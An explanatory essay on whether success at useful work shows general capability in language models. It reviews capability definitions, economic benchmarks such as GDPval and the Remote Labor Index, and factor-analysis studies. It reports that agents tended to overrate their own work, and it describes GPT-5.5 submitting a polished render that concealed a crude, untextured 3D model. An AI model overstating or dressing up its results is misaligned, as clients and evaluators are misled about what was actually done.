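# Whether general capability can be inferred from success on useful tasks in language models

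## What does it mean to infer general capability from useful work?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs first trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. People use them to write software, summarise documents, draft letters and analyse data, and firms pay for the results. But they have also failed at tasks most people find easy, most famously counting the letters in a word. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

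Many people infer that a model is generally capable because it succeeds at many useful tasks, such as paid work, though few state the argument outright. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with scoring rules) as if they were general capabilities. For example, they credit a model that scores well on a mathematics benchmark with mathematical reasoning in general. Because the conclusion extends to tasks nobody has tried, success on the tried tasks can at most make it likely. How likely depends on what "succeeds" and "generally capable" mean.

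Inferring general capability from success on one task usually works well enough with people, which may be why it feels natural with models. In *Generality* (March 2025), Gaynor describes asking a language model for a music player that runs in a web page, which it wrote flawlessly. A few days later he asked the same model to change a library he had written in the programming language Rust, and it failed badly. He would expect a human programmer who could do the first task to manage the second. He does not name the model, and two requests are only anecdotal evidence. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, makes the broader claim that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI systems. That is probably too strong, since *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that scores on twelve benchmarks tended to rise together across 96 model configurations.

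### Performance, skill and capability

Performance is the recorded output of a model on a particular input under particular settings. Skill is doing well on many instances of one kind of task, such as translating German contracts. Capability is what the model could do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has set them up.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) explains the gap between performance and capability with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Even if he can, he will make mistakes in a dark room. Similarly, the wording of a request, the method for picking each next word and even the way the software splits text into pieces can all change a language model's score, so failure under one set of conditions does not establish that the model lacks the capability.

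Success can also be misleading evidence of general capability. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has seen them before and remembers the labels. That would be good evidence of his memory but no evidence that he can detect a forgery. Harding and Sharadin cite work finding that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had memorised most of a dataset meant to test reasoning about cause and effect. They also give the example of a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question. If it is then asked for 23 plus 34, it answers correctly without doing any addition.

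Their definition is meant to handle both kinds of error. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is "trying". "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the output is that the model is aiming at the task. They test for this by checking that the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same otherwise. In addition, for example, changing one of the numbers should change the answer, but writing "plus" instead of the symbol should not. They admit that the test has limits. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters, so there are few irrelevant changes to test.

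A customer who receives a correct answer has what she paid for, whether the model worked it out or recalled it. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by separating a generic ability from an ability specific to one setting. On their account, a model that has memorised the answer to every question it will ever meet in some job has the ability to do that job in that setting. A record of completed work therefore supports the claim that the model can do that sort of work in that setting. Claims about other settings need further evidence, for the same reason that Kevin's success with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two are similar.

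### What "generally capable" can mean

People sometimes call a model generally capable if it does well on average over a wide range of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They treat it as a matter of degree, with many dimensions.

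Others mean that the model has a single underlying ability that accounts for its success across the various tasks. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a case for taking such an ability seriously in humans. It argues that evolution selected our ancestors for solving problems, and that although they rarely met an engineering problem harder than making a spear, their descendants went on to solve far harder ones. This argument infers general capability from useful tasks, and for humans the inference was correct. The human example shows that pressure to do useful things can produce broad ability, but it cannot settle whether training does the same for language models.

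A third meaning of general capability is the ability to learn new tasks quickly, from little experience. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the AI researcher François Chollet with separating success at specific tasks from adaptability across environments. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, draw a similar line between actual performance and the potential to acquire any skill. Useful work is weakest as evidence for this meaning, because a list of finished jobs does not show how much practice each one took, and a developer can produce a skill with enough training on it. To measure learning, an evaluator has to give the model a new task and see how fast it improves.

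### Average performance without a hidden ability

Breadth and the single underlying ability are easy to run together, and Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, supply notation that keeps them apart. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all tasks a model might face. Write $f_M(t)$ for the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $Q$ be the task environment, a probability distribution that gives each task a weight according to how often it comes up. The generality of a model is then its expected performance over the environment:

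$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

In words: pick tasks at random according to $Q$, score the model on each, and take the long-run average.

They contrast this with two other assumptions behind the evaluation of models. What they call stability is the assumption that some fixed set of tasks $S$ remains representative, so that evaluators can score a model by combining its results on $S$ alone:

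$$E_S(M) = F\big((f_M(t))_{t \in S}\big)$$

where $F$ is whatever rule combines the scores. Realism is the assumption that each model has an inner quantity $I(M)$, a list of $k$ numbers standing for its intelligence, and that a function $g_t$ for each task turns that quantity into a score:

$$E_R(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[g_t(I(M))]$$

Inferring general capability from useful work means concluding that $E_G$ is high from the fact that $E_S$ is high, with useful tasks as $S$.

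Dhar and colleagues argue that one can accept generality without realism. They tell a story about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises the average over all three sports and gets a robot that adapts to each. The second focuses on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third postulates an "athletic intelligence" and tries to derive every sport from it, which fails because the sports make incompatible demands. Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, so the story is not evidence about robots or models. The logical point still holds, because an evaluator can compute $E_G$ without a theory of intelligence, just as a school can compute a pupil's average mark without a theory of talent.

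Dhar and colleagues also argue that intelligence need not be real just because people who are good at one thing are often good at others. Such correlations can arise because the tasks have overlapping demands and because some learning biases help with many problems at once. If so, a separate quantity called intelligence explains nothing extra.

Realism as they define it also rules out very little, which makes it hard to test. If every model has a different number as its $I(M)$, and $g_t$ is a lookup table that returns whatever score the model with that number got on $t$, the equation holds for any scores. The assumption rules out much only when $k$ is small and the functions are simple. For example, if $I(M)$ is a single number and every $g_t$ strictly increases with it, a model that beats another on one task must beat it on all of them, which evaluators can check.

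A single underlying ability would be a reason to expect good results on tasks nobody has tried, but an average score alone is not, so without that ability the inference needs another basis. Dhar and colleagues suggest two. The first is overlap in what tasks demand, which supports predictions only as far as the overlap extends. The second is random sampling. Their theorem states that scoring a model on $n$ tasks instead of one cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, assuming evaluators draw the tasks independently from the task distribution $Q$. The proof splits the error into a part that shrinks with the number of questions per task, $m$, and a part that shrinks only with the number of tasks, $n$. Their final bound, of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$, omits the second part and cannot be right in that form, because it implies that endless questions on a single task would reveal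 the average over all tasks. Still, testing more kinds of task reduces error that more questions of the same kind cannot, provided the kinds are drawn at random.

Evaluators choose useful tasks because someone values the result and someone else can grade it, so the tasks are not a random sample of everything a model might do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, takes its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its $Q$ is in effect paid work in those occupations, and a high score supports a claim about that work if the tasks represent it well. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan and Hatgis-Kessell, 2026) widens $Q$ to the whole US labour economy, using real users' questions to language models where possible and synthetic ones elsewhere. This larger $Q$ still consists of work that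 employers pay for.

An average score also hides which tasks an agent succeeds on. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. One gets some credit on every task, and the other fails two of them completely. Sorting the items by difficulty shows that the second agent is consistently good at the easy ones, while the first, which had looked more general, misses every item in one domain. Dhar and colleagues accept that a mean alone is not enough, and elsewhere in their paper they measure generality by how success falls off with difficulty.

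### Useful and pointless tasks

A task is useful if someone wants its result for a reason other than testing the model. Counting the letters in a word is the standard example of a pointless task, one whose result has no use except as a test. A model's failure at it can seem unimportant because nobody needed the count.

A task is pointless if nobody has a use for its result, but doing it may require exactly the same operations as a useful task. For example, a crossword setter counts letters to check whether a word fills nine squares, and a clerk counts characters to check whether an address fits a form that takes forty. A pointless task can also become useful when somebody finds a use for its result, even though the task still requires the same operations.

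We can describe what a task requires without mentioning its value. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a system called ADeLe, which scores the demands of any task on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Two tasks could therefore have the same profile even if a company pays for one and nobody wants the other.

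Invented languages are a harder case than letter counting. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models that had done well on established reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in constructed languages. The paper finds the objection that such puzzles test something other than reasoning unconvincing, because much of what people call reasoning involves abstracting over meaning. It argues that the benchmarks more plausibly fail to measure what they claim to. This argument is about what the word "reasoning" covers. Stronger evidence would be a finding that the models worst at invented languages also do worse at useful work requiring the same abstraction.

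An odd failure also proves little by itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such failures to optical illusions. These fool nearly everyone, but nobody treats them as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, they hold that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability beyond it.

### Two models with the same useful score

Suppose models A and B each succeed 80% of the time on each of ten useful tasks, such as fixing a software bug or summarising a report. On each of ten pointless tasks, such as counting letters or solving puzzles in an invented language, A succeeds 70% of the time and B 20%. Anyone who looks only at the useful tasks will judge the models equally capable.

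Whether A and B are equally general depends on $Q$. If the useful tasks together carry a share $w$ of the weight and the remaining weight is spread evenly over the other tasks, then A's generality is $0.8w + 0.7(1-w)$ and B's is $0.8w + 0.2(1-w)$. The last column below gives the possible range of a model's generality given only its useful score.

| Weight on the ten useful tasks | Model A | Model B | Range left open by the useful score |
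|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.90 |

The useful score determines generality only to within a range of width $1-w$. The two models are also a counterexample to the strict form of realism, in which each model has a single capability number and its score on every task strictly increases with that number. Under that view, two models that tie on any one useful task must tie on all tasks.

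The choice of weights can decide which model has the higher average. If B's useful score were raised to 0.85 and the other scores stayed the same, B would have the higher average when useful tasks carry more than about 91% of the weight, and A would have it below that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice of such weights over all possible goals and environments is arbitrary, so any single number for general intelligence will have alternatives that are about as plausible. The choice is easier for a particular purpose, since a firm that wants a model for its accounts department can take that department's work as $Q$ and ignore the rest.

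One could also give pointless tasks no weight in general, since by definition nobody wants their results. This is the top row of the table, where the inference from useful work is nearly automatic because "generally capable" now means "good at useful tasks". Even then, the ten tasks are a small part of the useful ones. A customer next month might need a model to check thousands of serial numbers for missing characters. That useful job was not among the ten, and it requires the same counting that B gets wrong four times in five. B's score on the pointless tasks would have been a warning, but the ten useful scores gave no warning because they were identical for A and B.

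## How much useful work do language models complete?

The argument from useful work to general capability assumes that language models already do a lot of useful work. How true this is depends on the kind of work tested. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares these three benchmarks.

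### What the four benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time professionals take | How evaluators judge the work | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours on average | Experts compare it blind with a professional's work | The experts prefer the model's work or call it a tie |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 | Three people compare it with the freelancer's work and vote | A reasonable client would accept it as at least equal |
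| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours on average | A language model checks it against a rubric | The work contains the facts in the rubric |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Projects that run for several weeks | A rubric lists the criteria | The work meets every criterion |

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations with the highest total earnings in each of nine sectors, provided at least 60% of the occupation's tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns a spreadsheet.

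An expert in the same occupation then ranks the model's work against the professional's, typically spending over an hour on each comparison. The blinding is imperfect, since xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The scores that Patwardhan and colleagues published come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, so they are weak evidence about any single occupation. The 74% is for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Epoch AI charts the win rate by default, while Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties, because on some tasks there may be little room to improve on the professional's work.

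Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance work that people had already done. By advertising in 43 categories of the freelance platform Upwork, they bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers, at an average of $41 per project. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, for which the original clients had paid a median of $200. The model receives the client's brief and whatever files the freelancer needed. One of the longest projects, which reportedly took 60 hours, calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, starting from photographs.

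Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the projects with detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They instead ask evaluators for an overall judgment, and define the automation rate as the share of projects that pass. They report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high by chance because nearly all projects fail. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The team's audit of every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success is more reassuring.

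For its APEX-Agents benchmark, Mercor had investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers devise the tasks. The model gets a prompt and a simulated workplace full of files and applications, many of them irrelevant. For example, it may have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it, when the files also include an unrelated client's papers and other countries' privacy laws. About 90% of the tasks call for a written answer, and a language model checks whether the answer contains the right facts.

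AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests models on knowledge work. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, its projects draw on thousands of fragments, such as chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

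The 3% partly reflects the scoring rule. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 on only about 12% of tasks, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. A model could do most of what such a project requires and still score close to zero. Whether the rule is too harsh depends on the criteria, because a client might accept a report that lacks one detail but reject it for lacking another.

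### Why the February 2026 scores differ

The three February scores come from two models, GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the other two, but the difference in models explains little of the gap. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% in the rankings for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* at a medium setting. The length of the work does not explain the gap well either. Models did much worse on APEX-Agents tasks than on GDPval tasks, though the APEX-Agents tasks take professionals less than a third as long. Within the RLI, success also did not fall as projects got longer.

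How the developers chose their tasks matters more. APEX-Agents' developers used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made them differ from ordinary work. GDPval's reviewers checked that tasks were realistic and representative, with only a basic filter for difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which tilted their benchmark towards design, video and 3D work and excluded back-end programming, the code behind the parts of a website or application that users never see. Models are comparatively good at writing code, so a freelance benchmark with more coding might well have produced a higher score.

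The benchmarks also differ in what the model has to produce. GDPval deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, and APEX-Agents answers are mostly text. The Remote Labor Index includes music, animation, architectural drawings and 3D models, which language models are generally worse at producing and checking. The few projects that models completed at launch fit this explanation fairly well. They included report writing, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts, along with sound effects and logos, which a model can get from a separate audio or image generator. This difference is probably the largest single reason for the 4%, although nobody has tested it with everything else held fixed.

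Models may do worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval partly because the surroundings are messier. In GDPval, the prompt and attached files contain everything the model needs except what it can look up online. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks in a separate experiment, performance dropped. But messiness cannot explain the score on the Remote Labor Index, which is the lowest of the February scores, because models there receive only the files they need.

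The remaining factor is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. Brand and Burnham suspect that poor scaffolds held models back on both low-scoring benchmarks. The APEX-Agents scaffold has 79 tools, many of which only wrap ordinary Python tools that a model could probably use better directly. The first Remote Labor Index runs set a one-hour limit on projects that took people days, and the scaffold ran on Linux, which Photoshop does not support. But Brand and Burnham note that the developers installed more software and extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. On GDPval, better prompting raised GPT-5's preference rate by 5 percentage points, a useful gain but a small one compared with a gap of 70 points.

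### The Remote Labor Index since October 2025

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The last column of this table converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

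The Center for AI Safety's July post, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, now reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the benchmark's 240 freelance projects. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company that developed the benchmark with the Center, gives the same figure. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1%, but the team had evaluated only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The better figure is 15.8%, because it covers the whole benchmark. The Decoder added that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. That calculation assumes 35 successes, whereas 15.8% of 240 is 38, so the model presumably passed three of the 22.

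If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, chance could move a score of 15.8% to between roughly 12% and 21%. The rise from 2.5% is much larger than that variation, but small differences between models could be due to chance.

Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Under the original rules, a model could spend at most $30 on a project. By July, the Center for AI Safety had raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. It also allowed 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and over 30 professional applications. The Center had also added a critic, a second copy of the agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. It found the critic especially useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

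The July post has results in this setup only for the three newest models, so it does not show how much an older model would have gained from the setup. But both Anthropic models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, where Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Fable 5's larger budget mostly offset its higher price, so much of the difference is probably due to the model. GPT-5.5's 6.3% is harder to compare because GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI.

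The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking of 10 November. The report lists Claude Opus 5.5 second with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project. Claude Fable 5.1, the leading model's immediate predecessor, scored 17.9%. One model therefore accounts for the whole jump from about 20% to 41%, and a single result on 240 projects needs confirming before anyone relies much on it. The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which fits the dates in the table, though the Dutch report points out that a percentage cannot keep doubling for long.

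The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally, so Mazeika and colleagues also added up what clients had paid for the projects each model completed. At launch, Butterfly Effect's AI agent Manus had completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it had mostly completed cheaper projects. If newer models do the same, a 41% automation rate would represent less than 41% of the money clients paid.

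### Can a language model do the judging?

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and models produce far more work than people can inspect. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge and tested whether it could replace human evaluators. The judge, an agent running on a leading model, opened and inspected the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

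The researchers first calibrated the judge on four older systems, for which human evaluators had found a combined automation rate of 3.3%. They adjusted the judge's threshold for accepting work until its rate was also about 3%. Then they applied the judge, unchanged, to two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
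| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The researchers set the threshold to produce the match on the older systems, so that match is not evidence of accuracy. A judge can reach the right total while accepting the wrong projects. The real test is the newer models, where other reasonable thresholds gave similar overstatements.

The Center's explanation is that judging these projects requires the same skills as doing them. To check a 3D model, an evaluator has to open it in the right program, rotate it and inspect the geometry, and operating such software is one of the things current language models do worst. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude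 and untextured, which an evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed.

This may explain why the error grew with newer models. If a judge relies on how finished the work looks, and newer models make work look more finished, the judge will accept more of it whether or not the substance has improved. The Center did not test this explanation directly, but it fits both the bathroom example and the numbers.

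The automated judge was much better at ranking the models. Its ordering had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ordering, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it correctly placed the two newer models well above the rest. So an automated judge can help show which model is better, but it is a poor guide to how much work any model completes.

That limits what we can learn from the latest GDPval results. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and they do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders. In a separate version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, a language model compares pairs of models' work, and the results are converted into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs GDPval-AA, reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had taken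 a clear lead with a score of 1932. But GDPval-AA includes no human work, so its scores only rank models against each other and cannot be converted into a rate of matching professionals or used to update the 74% figure.

Judging is easier in APEX-Agents, because the judge mostly checks whether a written answer contains particular facts. Brand and Burnham think this is reasonable, and the bathroom problem hardly arises when there is no 3D model to open.

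### Tasks and jobs

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show whether a model could hold a job. A benchmark task comes with a complete description and ends when the model submits its work, while someone with a job also has to find out what needs doing, ask colleagues what they meant, notice when a request conflicts with company policy, and deal with the consequences.

Brand and Burnham make this argument about GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. In all three, the model gets one prompt and returns one set of results, whereas people at work usually go back and forth over goals and drafts. The tasks are also separated from the wider business, and the developers have removed confidential details, which may make the material simpler than the original. If models reached the top scores, Brand and Burnham would expect a change like the one programmers have seen, with people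 spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. They would not expect whole digital professions to disappear.

Patwardhan and colleagues left out of their benchmark tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams, such as project management. They accept that a model with a perfect score could still do worse than people on the excluded work.

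The distinction between a task and a job is weaker for freelancers than for employees. Each project in the Remote Labor Index is a whole paid commission, and a freelancer's work may consist largely of such commissions. Brand and Burnham note that the tidy briefs are more realistic for freelance work than for office work. Someone who sells logos or sound effects on Upwork could lose most of their income to a model that cannot do any employee's job. But freelancers also have to find clients and work out what they want, and the benchmark covers neither.

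A model can also help with a task that it cannot do unaided. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed scenarios in which an expert asks a model for a deliverable, checks it, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the work personally if the model keeps failing. In those scenarios, this could save the expert time and money compared with working alone. A score of 74%, or even 41%, may therefore understate how much models help people, but it overstates how much work people can hand over, since someone still has to find out which results are bad.

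Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless think that high scores would be evidence of broader ability. They contrast such an AI with the calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the jobs they moved to, because it has no general cognitive skills. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general skills that people have, and so could take on new jobs as they appeared. Overfitting here means learning the tasks in a test, or very similar ones, at the expense of the ability to do others. If a developer can raise a score by training on work that resembles the benchmark, the same 41% could come from a broadly capable model or from one trained heavily on similar tasks.

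## Does success on some tasks predict success on others?

A high score on the Remote Labor Index would be evidence of broad ability if the models that do best at its freelance projects also tend to do best at other tasks. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on quite different ones, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. Researchers now apply his approach to language models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests.

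### How to extract a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Suppose a developer releases four models in succession, and each takes an arithmetic test and a translation test.

| Model | Arithmetic | Translation | Arithmetic, standardised | Translation, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
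| 3 | 60 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The analyst standardises a column by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Model 1 scored 1.34 standard deviations below average on both tests.

The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Here every extra 20 points on arithmetic comes with an extra 15 on translation, so the correlation is 1.

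Finally, the analyst finds the weighted sum of the standardised columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Its share of the total variation measures how well one number per model can replace the whole table. In the example, one number replaces both columns without any loss, so the share is 100%. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the share is

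$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in their scores, compared with 8% if the tests were unrelated. This percentage adds little information beyond the average correlation.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It sets aside the variation unique to each test and looks for a few factors that account for the variation the tests share. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often run the same calculation on tables of random numbers and discard any factor no larger than chance would produce. Some studies report the largest factor as a percentage of all the variation, while others report it as a percentage of only the shared variation, which gives a higher figure for the same data.

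### What the studies of language models found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in performance, and the largest accounted for 33%.

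That result partly reflects the method, so it is weaker evidence against a general factor than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that makes factors easier to interpret and spreads the variation among them. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above a single component would have captured at least 58% of the variation. Their three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, which they attributed to the small number of language models.

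In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near copies, and kept 591 with scores on twelve tests. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than those for people, whose scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor accounting for 40% to 50% of the variation.

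Part of that strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they measured nearly the same thing. None of the twelve tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have inflated the general factor, and they avoid calling it general intelligence.

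Work from 2026 has found general factors at least as large. Kearns analysed 19 sets of puzzles, such as tracking objects as people swap them, from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu both used scores published by Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent.

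| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of all variation, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variation |
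| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation |

Zhu's study bears most directly on useful work, because four of its twelve tests, including GDPval, stand in for paid work or agentic work, which takes many steps with software tools. These four correlated with tests of academic knowledge almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor. Exam questions are pointless tasks in the sense used earlier, since whoever sets them already has the answers. In these data, then, models that are better at useful tasks are mostly better at some pointless ones too. However, some of the 96 entries are the same model at different reasoning settings, so the effective sample is smaller than 96.

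Krakauer's 90% is the highest share in the table and is based on the fewest models. When he divided the models by period, using four tests, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models have begun to specialise, particularly in either long chains of reasoning or broad recall, but says that four models are too few to confirm this.

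Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides better evidence of some specialisation. It used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The largest component captured about half the variation, less than in most of the studies above, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied. They included video, computer use and the game Factorio as well as mathematics and code.

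A smaller component was borderline by the random-numbers test. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it was named "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks this pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on models that write software.

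### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on the observation that a single number can summarize much of a model's performance across benchmarks. The index gives each model one capability score, even though no model has taken every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

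The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes as capability moves away from that point. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. A model gets a high capability if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high difficulty if capable models do badly on it.

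Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with 150 points should score 59% and 72%. Which benchmark a model does better on therefore depends on its capability, even though capability is a single number.

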